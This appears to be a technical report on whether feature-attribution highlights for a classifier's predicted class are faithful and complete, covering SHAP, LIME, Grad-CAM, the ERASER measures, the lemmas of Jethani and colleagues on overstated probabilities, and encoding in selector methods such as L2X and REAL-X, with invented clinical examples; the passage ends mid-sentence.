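# Faithfulness and completeness of explanations that highlight evidence for a predicted class

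## How highlighting for a predicted class works

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The input may be a hospital note, a photograph of a retina or a heart tracing. There may be two classes, such as "readmitted within 30 days" and "not readmitted", or many. Most classifiers give each class a probability, and these probabilities add up to 100%. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, whether 99% or 52%.

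Feature attribution tries to show what in the note produced the model's probability. A feature is a part of the input, such as a word, a patch of an image or a stretch of a signal, and an attribution method gives each feature a score for how much it matters to the model's output. Many methods give signed scores, where a positive score means the feature raises the output and a negative score means it lowers it. Other methods allow no negative scores, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of how researchers define good explanations.

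Readers rarely see all the scores. A note can run to a thousand words, so the software colours only the top few percent by score. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call the selected features an "explanation" and point out that one set of scores can yield many explanations, depending on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 5%, a thousand-word note has fifty coloured words and 950 plain ones. A plain word may have made no difference to the model or counted heavily against the prediction, and the reader can't tell which from the highlighting.

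Scores also depend on the class being explained. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, different features support "cat" and "dog". Jethani and colleagues call a method class-dependent if its scores change with the class, and they put most widely used methods in this group. When the software picks the predicted class, the result is a predicted-class explanation, which highlights the features that score highest for that class.

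### An invented readmission note

In this invented example, a model estimates a patient's risk of readmission from four phrases in a discharge note. The model adds up the phrases' contributions in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of readmission to the probability of no readmission. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% probability of readmission, and positive log-odds mean a higher probability.

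| Part of the calculation | Contribution to the log-odds of readmission |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.4 |
| "prior admission" | +0.9 |
| "home oxygen" | +0.6 |
| "lives with daughter" | −0.5 |
| "follow-up booked" | −0.5 |
| Total | +0.1 |

The baseline alone corresponds to a probability of 40%. The total of 0.1 corresponds to about 52%, so readmission is the predicted class by a narrow margin.

Now the software explains the predicted class and keeps the top half of the phrases, so it colours "prior admission" and "home oxygen". Together with the baseline, those two phrases give −0.4 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.1, or a probability of about 75%. The other two phrases stay plain. They are contrary evidence, meaning features that lower the probability of the predicted class. A reader who relies only on the coloured phrases has grounds to estimate 75%, but the model's estimate is 52%.

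Ranking by absolute size would not help, because 0.9 and 0.6 would still be the largest numbers. Highlighting three phrases would include one piece of contrary evidence, but the display would then need a second colour, or readers will mistake that phrase for support.

A small change in the model can also reverse which phrases are highlighted. If the baseline were −0.6 instead of −0.4, as might happen in a hospital with fewer readmissions, the total would be −0.1, or about 48%, and the predicted class would become "not readmitted". The software would then colour "lives with daughter" and "follow-up booked", which by themselves give −1.6, or a 17% probability of readmission. The estimate that the coloured phrases support would drop from 75% to 17%, although the model's estimate would move by only a few points.

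### Where the scores come from

Many attribution methods remove a feature and measure how the output changes. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 methods work this way. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they track and how they summarize the effects. Most models cannot run with part of their input missing, so some methods replace the feature with a zero or a neutral grey, and others average the output over the values that the feature takes in other cases.

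SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, sums up the effects with the Shapley value. This comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution when it joins every possible subset of the other features:

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

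Here d is the number of features, S runs over the subsets that leave out feature i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when it has only the features in S. The fraction gives equal weight to every order of adding the features. If a model adds 1.0 to the log-odds only when both "chest" and "pain" appear, adding the first of these words changes nothing and adding the second contributes the full 1.0. Each word comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

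The order makes no difference in the readmission note because the model adds up the features' contributions. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. If "prior admission" has a weight of 1.2 and appears in a quarter of all notes, its score in a note that contains it is 1.2 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.9, as shown in the table.

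LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many copies of the input with random words or image patches missing and records the classifier's probability for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to these results, counting the copies closest to the original most. The linear model's weights are the scores. LIME also limits the number of features in that model so that a person can understand them.

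Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional neural networks, a type of image classifier. Their inner layers hold grids of numbers, called feature maps, that respond to visual patterns in different parts of the image. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score for a class responds to changes in each map, averages that response into one weight per map, and adds up the maps using those weights. The sum is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in some of the networks used in the paper. Finally, Grad-CAM sets every negative cell to zero.

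Methods like these often disagree about the same prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. They trace many of the disagreements to choices that users seldom see, such as what counts as a missing feature, and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. Disagreement between methods is a separate problem from the omission of negative evidence. A display that shows only the top of a ranking leaves out the features that count against the predicted class, even if every method agrees on the ranking.

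### Where contrary evidence drops out

With two classes, SHAP computes the evidence against the predicted class even though the display omits it. The log-odds of "not readmitted" are the log-odds of "readmitted" with the sign reversed. Shapley values are linear, so reversing the sign of a model's output reverses the sign of every score, and the scores for "not readmitted" are −0.9, −0.6, +0.5 and +0.5. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) lists linearity among the properties that an attribution method should have. Evidence against one class is therefore evidence for the other, and the display could show it in a second colour. The same holds for probabilities, since the probability of one class is 100% minus that of the other and a constant has no effect on the scores.

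The LIME paper describes displays that show evidence both for and against the predicted class, and displays that show only the evidence for it. In its opening example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees "sneeze" and "headache" in green as support and "no fatigue" in red as evidence against. For image classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that one may wish to highlight only the patches with positive weight, because these give a sense of why the model would find that class in the picture. The scoring method is the same in both cases. For linear text classifiers, *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) describes a simple procedure for separating the two sides. It multiplies each word's weighted frequency in the document by its coefficient for the predicted class, puts positive products in a supporting list and negative products in a contradicting list, and keeps the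 top few of each.

Grad-CAM discards contrary evidence earlier, while computing the heat map. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because they want only the features with a positive influence on the class, and because negative pixels probably belong to other categories. Without this step, their maps were worse at locating objects. The choice is sensible for finding a cat in a photograph, but it makes a region with a value of −3 look the same as one with a value of 0, and nobody can recover the difference from the heat map. To see the contrary evidence, the paper suggests reversing the sign of the gradients and running the method again, which gives a second map showing the regions whose removal would make the model more confident. At least some newer work still sets negative values to zero, including the method in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025),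 which does so before extracting six main visual features for a class.

Explanation is harder with three or more classes because the scores for one class no longer determine the scores for the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately. Researchers usually compute Shapley values one class at a time too, but Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) object in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* that this ignores how the class probabilities relate to one another.

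In an invented example, classes A, B and C start with equal raw scores, so each has a probability of 33%. (The classifier converts raw scores to probabilities with softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials.) One phrase adds 0.2 to A's raw score and 1.0 to B's, which changes the probabilities to 25% for A, 55% for B and 20% for C. A different phrase adds 0.2 to A's raw score and 1.0 to C's instead, which gives 25% for A, 20% for B and 55% for C. Both phrases have the same effect on A, so a reader who sees only the scores for A cannot tell which rival has gained.

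In that case, the raw score of A went up while its probability went down. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves in general that a feature that contributes weakly to a class can receive a negative score when the score is based on probability. This happens when the feature raises the rival classes' raw scores by more, on an average weighted by how likely each rival is. So a method that works from raw scores, such as Grad-CAM, could count a feature as support even though it makes the class less likely.

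Some evidence comes from what the input lacks. If "home oxygen" does not appear in a note, the patient's risk is lower than it would otherwise be. The linear SHAP formula gives the missing phrase a negative score, but highlighting cannot show that score because the phrase is not in the note. Image classifiers have a similar gap. *What is Missing?* (2026) reports that standard attribution for a target class leaves most absence-based evidence hidden, because any one image contains only some of the concepts that matter. The paper addresses this by also computing attributions for the target class on images from other classes.

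### Faithfulness and two kinds of completeness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. The term is broad, and Subhash and colleagues warn that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the supporting evidence, and proposes two measures of faithfulness. Both use p, the model's probability for the predicted class.

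- Comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)
- Sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence falls when one deletes the highlighted words. Low sufficiency means that the highlighted words are enough by themselves to support the prediction. (The name is confusing, since a lower number is better.)

In the readmission note, deleting the two coloured phrases leaves log-odds of −1.4, or a probability of 0.198. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.525 − 0.198 = 0.327, and sufficiency is 0.525 − 0.750 = −0.225. A mixed pair, "prior admission" and "lives with daughter", gives log-odds of zero on its own. That is a probability of 0.500, close to the model's estimate of 0.525 for the full note. Yet the mixed pair does worse on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of only 0.099 and a sufficiency of 0.025.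 The one-sided coloured pair scores better partly because the probability it gives on its own, 0.750, overshoots the model's estimate.

Negative sufficiency also occurs in real data. When DeYoung and colleagues ranked words with LIME, average sufficiency was negative on three of the seven datasets: −0.128 for reports of clinical trials, −0.154 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages and −0.079 for a reading-comprehension set. On these datasets, the model was on average more confident in its prediction when given only the selected words than when given the whole text. Random words gave −0.026, 0.005 and 0.081, so shortening the text does not by itself explain the result. Removing evidence against the predicted class would produce this pattern. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers respond erratically to fragments, since they were mediocre on all three datasets and had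 been trained on full texts.

Neither measure tests for completeness of evidence, meaning whether an explanation includes the important features both for and against the predicted class. ERASER calls a set of human markings "comprehensive" if it covers all the evidence *supporting* the answer. Some of the definitions that Subhash and colleagues collect are broader and require an explanation to include every feature that is important to the model's prediction. The highlight without "follow-up booked" is unfaithful by that standard, but acceptable if an explanation only has to show what supports readmission.

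Completeness of evidence is easily confused with the completeness axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. SHAP has the same property, called "local accuracy". The readmission scores satisfy the axiom because they add up to 0.5 (0.9 + 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5) and the output rises by 0.5, from −0.4 to 0.1. The scores of the coloured phrases alone add up to 1.5. A developer can therefore correctly say that a product uses a method with complete attributions even though the screen shows only the positive ones.

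### Comparing a highlight with the full input

Measuring how far a highlight misleads requires comparing the probabilities it supports with those the full input supports. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of a hundred patients a 52% risk of returning, about 52 will return. Someone who reads only the highlights and infers a 75% risk from each will expect 75 to return, about 23 too many. Jethani and colleagues extend the idea to explanations, defining a selection of features as well calibrated when the class probabilities it supports match those the full input supports.

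They measure the mismatch with the KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. For a distribution P from the full input and a distribution Q from the selected features, it is the sum over all classes of P × log(P / Q), and it is zero when the two are equal. In the readmission note, the KL divergence from the full note is 0.12 for the one-sided pair and about 0.001 for the mixed pair. This measure ranks the two pairs in the opposite order from sufficiency and comprehensiveness because it penalises a gap in either direction and includes every class.

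For the invented model, we can compute Q by leaving terms out of a sum. This doesn't work for a real classifier, so Jethani and colleagues train a second model, called a surrogate, to compute Q. During training they blank out features at random, so that the surrogate learns to predict the label from whatever remains. If the training succeeds perfectly, the surrogate gives the true probability of each class for patients who share the visible features. Given only "prior admission" and "home oxygen", it would return the share of patients with those two phrases in their notes who were readmitted, whatever else the notes contain.

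That share may not be 75%. It will be lower if most patients who go home on oxygen also have a follow-up appointment, because the records then already reflect the appointment's protective effect. A knowledgeable nurse might allow for this without thinking about it. The size of any overstatement therefore depends on which features tend to occur together in real patients, and can't be worked out by simple addition.

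Jethani and colleagues prove that a predicted-class explanation can make the predicted class look more likely than it is, even when the explanation contains no errors. "Prior admission" and "home oxygen" correctly identify what supports readmission, but they are a poor guide to how likely readmission is. The open questions are how often and by how much highlights make the predicted class look too likely in real models, and whether people who read highlights use them to judge likelihood at all.

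## Constructed examples in which contrary evidence disappears

Jethani and colleagues prove three lemmas about the probabilities that a selection of features supports. Two of the proofs use examples, each with an imaginary dataset of two features and an explainer, which is a rule that picks one of the two to show. The probabilities can be calculated directly from the set-up, so any gap between those given the selection and those given the full input comes from the choice of feature, not from a badly trained model.

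In all three lemmas, the probability that a selection supports is the one that an ideal surrogate would return from the visible features alone.

### Explainers that know the outcome

The true label is the outcome that occurred, such as whether the patient came back. Old records include the true labels, so a developer working with them can use SHAP or LIME to find the features that support the recorded outcome. By Lemma 1, the top features can then predict the outcome better than the full input does. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage.

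"Better" here means a higher average log-likelihood. The log-likelihood of one case is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It is 0 for a probability of 100% and −0.69 for 50%, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

In the example, x1 is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and x2 is always 1/2. The outcome y is either 0 or 1, and

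P(y = 1) = (x1 + x2) / 2

so the probability ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Since x2 never varies, it carries no information, and someone who sees only x2 can do no better than 0.5. Someone who sees only x1 knows as much as someone who sees both.

The explainer uses the outcome to choose between x1 and x2. It shows x1 if x1 points towards the outcome that occurred, and x2 if x1 points the other way.

Suppose x1 is 0.2 and the outcome is 1. The full input gives that outcome a probability of (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35. Because x1 is evidence against that outcome, the explainer shows x2, which raises the probability to 0.5 and the log-likelihood from −1.05 to −0.69. If the outcome had been 0, the explainer would have shown x1, and the probability of 0 would have stayed at 0.65, the same as with the full input.

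The selection therefore never does worse than the full input, and it does better in the three cases out of eight where the outcome goes against x1. The average log-likelihood is −0.65 with both features and −0.55 with the selected one, although the proof relies only on the direction of this difference.

On these data, −0.65 is the best possible score for a model that knows x1 and x2 but not the label. The score of −0.55 is possible only because the explainer used the label to decide when to hide x1. This matters most when comparing explanation methods. If a method has seen the true label, grading it by how well its top features predict that label rewards it for hiding contrary evidence.

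Jethani and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a patient whose discharge summary supports a 55% chance of readmission and contains the words "pt denies chest pain". Without "denies", the patient may appear to have an 80% chance. Both percentages are illustrative. Removing "denies" reverses the meaning of the remaining words, whereas hiding x1 in the proof only leaves a gap. In a highlighted note, "denies" would still appear uncoloured directly before the coloured words. A reader is more likely to notice it there than a follow-up appointment mentioned three paragraphs later.

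### Explainers that see only the input

When software explains a prediction about a patient still in hospital, nobody knows the true label yet, so the software uses the predicted class instead. The model computes that class from the input, which means the explainer still works from the input alone. By Lemma 2, the features that any such explainer selects cannot achieve a higher average log-likelihood than the full input on any dataset.

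The proof rests on the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. According to this theorem, processing a piece of data cannot add information about something else. The argument has four steps:

1. The explainer turns the input into a selection without consulting the outcome, so the selection holds at most as much information about the outcome as the input does.
2. Information about the outcome is the uncertainty before seeing the data minus the uncertainty after. The uncertainty before is the same in both cases, so at least as much uncertainty remains after seeing the selection as after seeing the input.
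3. The remaining uncertainty, with its sign reversed, is the best average log-likelihood that anyone can achieve with those data. The best score from the selection is therefore no higher than the best score from the input.
4. Any other way of turning the selection into probabilities scores lower still, by the average KL divergence from the best way.

The last step covers a reader who uses the visible values without considering why the explainer picked them. Such a reader may fall short of the best possible score but can't exceed it. The theorem doesn't apply to the explainer in Lemma 1, because that explainer uses the outcome directly and so the first step fails.

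Lemma 2 rules out a false gain in accuracy across all cases together, but it does not limit how likely the predicted class may look in any single case.

### Overstating the predicted class

Lemma 3 states that, for some predicted-class explanation method and some input that can occur, the selected features make the predicted class more likely than the full input does.

The example has three classes and two features that are each 0 or 1. The value of x1 is 1 in 80% of cases, and x2 is 1 in half of them, independently of x1. The probability of class 1 is

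P(y = 1) = 1/2 + max((x1 − x2) / 2, 0)

and classes 2 and 3 share the remainder equally. Class 1 is certain when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. In every other case it has a probability of 0.5, against 0.25 for each of its rivals. Class 1 is therefore always the predicted class. (With only two classes, a probability of 0.5 would be a tie.)

A medical example, which is not in the paper, makes the algebra easier to follow. In it, class 1 is a complication, x1 is a risk marker, and x2 is a treatment that cancels the marker's effect. A patient with the marker and no treatment is sure to have the complication, and everyone else has a 50% chance of it.

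The explainer shows x1 if x1 is 1, and otherwise shows x2. That gives four cases:

| x1 | x2 | Share of cases | Feature shown | Probability of class 1 from that feature | True probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | x1 = 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Overstated |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | x1 = 1 | 0.75 | 1.0 | Understated |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | x2 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Correct |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | x2 = 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Overstated |

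The patient in the top row has the marker and has been treated, but the explainer shows only the marker. Half of all patients with the marker are untreated and certain to have the complication, and the other half are treated and have a 50% chance of it, so the risk given the marker alone is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This is higher than the patient's true risk of 0.5. The explainer produces the same display for the untreated patient in the next row, whose true risk is 1.0, so 0.75 is too low for that patient.

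In the bottom row, the patient has neither the marker nor the treatment, and the explainer shows only the missing treatment. Most untreated patients have the marker, so the missing treatment supports a value of 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The display leaves out that this patient is one of the few untreated patients without the marker.

Either overstated row is enough to prove the lemma, and the paper's proof ends there. This report adds the averages and Shapley values below.

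The probability of class 1 that the explanation supports averages 0.74, weighted by how often each case occurs, compared with a true average of 0.70. The average log-likelihood falls from −0.62 with the full input to −0.85 with the selected feature, as Lemma 2 requires. The bottom row shows how the predicted class can look more likely while the actual outcomes become harder to predict. Classes 2 and 3 together account for half of the outcomes in that row, but each has a probability of only 5% given the visible feature, which the logarithm penalises heavily.

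The errors in the top two rows are equally common and equally large in opposite directions, so they cancel, and the whole excess of 0.04 comes from the bottom row. A reader who knew that the explainer shows x2 only when x1 is 0 would avoid the error in that row, because a patient without the marker has a risk of 0.5. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses "encoding" for information that lies in the choice of features rather than their values.

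### Shapley values on the same example

Jethani and colleagues built the explainer by hand so that the proof would work. Real methods may not behave like this, so it is worth running a standard one on the same data.

The natural value for a subset of features is the probability of class 1 given those features. With no features, that is the overall average of 0.70. For the patient with both marker and treatment, it is 0.75 with x1 alone, 0.5 with x2 alone and 0.5 with both. Each feature can join either before or after the other, so its score is the average of two changes:

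φ(x1) = ½ [(0.75 − 0.70) + (0.5 − 0.5)] = 0.025

φ(x2) = ½ [(0.5 − 0.70) + (0.5 − 0.75)] = −0.225

The treatment has nine times the influence of the marker, in the opposite direction. A display of the top positive feature would nevertheless show the marker, and the marker alone supports 0.75. The same calculation for all four cases gives:

| x1 | x2 | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Top feature | Probability of class 1 from that feature | True probability |
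|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.025 | −0.225 | x1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.075 | +0.225 | x2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.100 | −0.100 | Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.300 | +0.100 | x2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Shapley values, the standard method, overstate class 1 for the same two patients as the hand-built explainer. The two methods differ only for the untreated patient with the marker, for whom Shapley values rank x2 first, which supports 0.9 instead of 0.75. This raises the average to 0.80, so Shapley values exaggerate more than the hand-built explainer, even though it was designed to exaggerate.

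Any explanation that leaves something out would produce some of these errors. A display that always showed x1 would also support 0.75 for the treated patient with the marker. But its errors would balance, giving an average of exactly 0.70, as would those of a display that always showed x2. The average rises above 0.70 only when the explainer chooses which one to show in each case to favour the predicted class, and the reader does not allow for that. This rise is a stronger reason for concern than Lemma 3, which an explainer that ignores the classes could also satisfy.

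Ranking by absolute size would help here. For the treated patient with the marker, it picks x2, which supports the true 0.5. In the other rows it gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, so it never overstates class 1 and averages 0.66. It did not help with the readmission note because the contrary evidence there was spread over two weaker phrases, while here it is concentrated in one strong feature. (SHAP-KL, a method that Jethani and colleagues designed to preserve the probabilities of all the classes, also ranks x2 first for the treated patient with the marker.)

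These Shapley values use conditional probabilities, so the hidden feature takes the values it would have among patients who have the same value of the visible one. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) report in *shapr* that almost all packages compute the simpler marginal Shapley values, which draw the hidden features from the whole population and ignore any link with the visible ones. Marginal values can mislead when features are strongly related, but here they equal the conditional ones because x1 and x2 are independent.

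Replacing a hidden value with zero, as Jethani and colleagues do when they run SHAP on images and heart tracings, does change the scores. For the treated patient with the marker, the marker now scores +0.25 and the treatment −0.25. The marker still ranks first by signed score, but the two scores have the same absolute value, so ranking by absolute value no longer determines which feature to show.

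### What an existence proof leaves open

Lemmas 1 and 3 are existence proofs. One example is enough to refute the claim that predicted-class explanations can never overstate the predicted class. In the example, the model is perfect, the visible feature is reported correctly, and half of the cases are overstated, so the fault doesn't depend on bad data or a rare input.

The proof does not show how often the fault occurs in real systems or how large it is, because the people who construct an example choose its numbers. If x1 were 1 in 99% of cases instead of 80%, a patient with neither marker nor treatment would appear to have a risk of 0.995 instead of 0.9, against a true 0.5, but such patients would make up only 0.5% of the total. The cutoff also matters, since the example hides one of two features and the gap disappears if the display includes both. A thousand-word note may repeat the same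 evidence several times, so that hiding most of it could make little difference, or its contrary evidence may be in one short phrase. Finding out how real systems behave requires measurements, and Jethani and colleagues made some on clinical data.

The proof is also not a reason to reject every explanation of a single class. Jethani and colleagues defend explaining a single class when it stays the same for all inputs. For example, a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule help it stop bacteria from growing has good reason to ask about growth inhibition every time, even for molecules that probably don't work, because the chemist wants to find ways to raise the probability of inhibition, not judge how high it already is.

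### When the model's probability is on the screen

Jethani and colleagues infer from Lemma 3 that users risk drawing false conclusions. This inference assumes that users estimate the probability from the selected features alone. But software can print "52%" beside the highlighted note, and a reader who believes that number doesn't need to estimate the probability.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction neither improves nor worsens the expected quality of decisions made by a perfectly rational person who already has both. Such a person could have computed the explanation unaided. Highlighting can therefore help or harm only readers who can't or don't take in everything in front of them. Guo and colleagues think that anyone who offers an explanation assumes the reader has such limits, because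 otherwise the reader would have no use for it.

A reader with all the SHAP scores could also add them up to recover the model's output, as *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes. For the treated patient with the marker, the sum is 0.70 + 0.025 − 0.225 = 0.5. A reader who sees only the positive score would get 0.725.

Real readers often judge by what is visible. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) ran an experiment with a selection rule much like that of a predicted-class explanation. A computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers that agreed with the guess, and added contrary ones only if it would otherwise have shown fewer than three. Participants knew the rule and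 had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

Suppose someone has guessed "above" and can see 110, 130, 130 and 150. These average 130, but the two missing numbers must be below 100, which makes them 70 on average, so the best estimate is 110. Many participants answered with the visible average. Enke estimated how far each person allowed for the missing numbers. For 60% of participants, the typical response was either fully rational or completely ignored what they couldn't see. An on-screen reminder about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people had not thought of them.

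This supports the premise for a display that shows highlights but no probability. It is weaker evidence for a display that shows both, because Enke never showed participants the answer they were trying to estimate.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. Its 27 participants solved abstract visual puzzles in three stages: alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation as well, which was either a heat map or a written rationale. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but did not raise confidence, which was 3.66 before and 3.61 after on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the explanation raised confidence to 3.81, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

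They knew the AI's past accuracy, about 76%, but not its confidence in each prediction. There was also no group that reconsidered a third time without an explanation, so some of the increase may come from having another look. In a second experiment, with 100 people, Cohen and colleagues showed some participants a heat map and others the AI's probability for each possible answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between those groups. No group received both, so the experiment could not test whether showing the probabilities cancels the effect of a one-sided highlight.

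Other evidence suggests that people pay more attention to the AI's certainty than to its explanations. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants received an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty or no explanation. Their average confidence in their own decisions was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference. Among people who read explanations of the verdict, confidence averaged 5.88 when the AI was certain and 5.52 when it was not, which suggests that the explanations did not stop them from noticing the uncertainty. But the uncertain cases may have been harder, which would lower confidence whether or not people paid attention to the AI.

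Jethani and colleagues did no experiments with people and leave the effect on human decisions to future work. They advise users to look at the explanations for every class, not only the selected one, but concede that this may be an unrealistic amount of work.

A printed probability would solve only part of the problem. Jethani and colleagues describe a clinician who is starting a shift and has time to read only the highlighted passages in a patient's notes. The model puts the patient's risk of death at 52%. The clinician can know that figure and still miss any evidence in the notes against death, which may be what should guide the patient's care that day. Guo and colleagues estimated a related loss using hospital records and chest X-rays. An ideal decision-maker with only a LIME or SHAP explanation gained far less than one with the patient's full data.

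## Selections that carry information the highlighted words do not

In the four-case example, a reader who knows the explainer's rule can correct one of its two overstatements, because the choice of feature reveals something that the feature's value does not. Puli and colleagues call this encoding. In their more extreme example, software explains a diagnosis of pneumonia or a common cold by showing only the patient's height when the full record makes pneumonia likely, and only their hair colour when it makes a cold likely. Neither fact is related to infection, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can infer the diagnosis from the display as accurately as from the full record.

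Encoding and omitting contrary evidence are easy to confuse because both hide features that matter. Both mislead people who read the highlights, but encoding also misleads researchers who grade highlights by how well they predict the label.

### How a selector learns to signal the class

SHAP and LIME run the model many times for each input, which is slow. A faster approach is to train a neural network, called a selector, that picks the important features of any input in one pass. Nobody has a list of correct picks to train it on, so methods such as L2X and INVASE train it jointly with a second network, the predictor, which receives only the picked features and has to predict the label. In its general form, the shared objective is to maximise the average of

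log-probability of the true label − λ × number of features picked

where λ sets the price of each feature. (L2X sets a fixed limit on the number instead.) The hope is that the selector will pick the few features that matter most.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that this objective can reward a selector for encoding the class in its choice of feature. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution picks at most one feature per input. The selector can assign a different feature to each class, classify the input itself, and pick the feature assigned to that class. The predictor then infers the class from the feature's position and ignores its value. No solution predicts better, and any solution that picks more features incurs a larger penalty.

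When the input leaves the label uncertain, the two networks can signal class probabilities in the same way. A 784-pixel image has 307,721 possible selections of at most two pixels, and each could stand for a different set of probabilities.

L2X sent such signals when Jethani and colleagues trained it to pick one pixel from each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from that pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image.

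Joint training can also drop a feature that determines which other features matter. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, may be such a feature in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is a good guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be a better one. A selector can pick the heart scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever picking troponin, because the predictor can infer the blood result from the type of image it receives. Jethani and colleagues prove that this solution scores better on the joint objective because it selects one fewer feature. A clinician would see the heart scan highlighted and not learn that the blood test was the reason. In three synthetic datasets with such a switching feature, L2X picked it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%, although it mattered for all of them.

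### Testing with random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X to detect encoding. It evaluates selections with a surrogate model trained on inputs whose features are hidden at random. The pattern of hidden features then carries no information about the label, so the surrogate can learn only from the visible values. Given the single pixels that L2X picked, EVAL-X identified 11.4% of the digits, little better than the 10% expected from guessing. On INVASE's selections, accuracy fell from 93.1% with INVASE's own predictor to 50.3% with EVAL-X.

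REAL-X, from the same paper, trains its predictor on inputs with randomly hidden features and trains its selector to pick features from which that predictor does well. On the digits, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X, and in the synthetic datasets REAL-X picked the switching feature every time. Two radiologists who compared four methods on chest X-rays almost always ranked REAL-X's highlights first.

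REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but the selector still receives the whole input, so features it leaves out can influence what it selects. Puli and colleagues tested this with images made of four patches, two coloured and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour determined which animal picture set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it selected that picture in every image, never a coloured patch. In the earlier tests REAL-X had selected the feature that determined which others set the label, but there it could select several features.

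### When a selection leaks nothing

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, give an exact condition. A selector is free of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends on the selected values alone, and not on the label or any hidden value. They illustrate leakage with two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, whose sum is the label:

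| x1 | x2 | Label | Shown | Label judged from the visible value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | x1 = 1 | 1 or 2, equally likely |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x2 = 1 | 1 or 2, equally likely |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x2 = 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 (25%), 1 (50%) or 2 (25%) |

Predicting a sum perfectly should require both bits. Each row has a different display, so someone who knows the rule can recover both bits and the label, even though the displays show only three of the eight values in the table.

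One can check the condition by changing a hidden value and seeing whether the selection changes. In the top row, the display shows x1. If x2 were 0 instead of 1, the display would show x2, so the selection of x1 depends on a hidden value. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this feature leakage when the selection reveals something about hidden features, and label leakage when it reveals something about the label. The top row has both, because the selection of x1 implies that x2 is 1 and that the label is 2.

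This use of "label leakage" differs from the one in the 2023 paper by Jethani and colleagues, where the explainer has access to the true label. Here the selector uses only the input, so Lemma 2 still applies. Such a selector can match the full input's accuracy, as it does in the table, but cannot exceed it.

Puli and colleagues define encoding by a nearly identical condition. Let v be a set of features, a their values, and E = 1 the event that the explainer selects exactly that set. The explanation encodes if, for displays that occur with positive probability,

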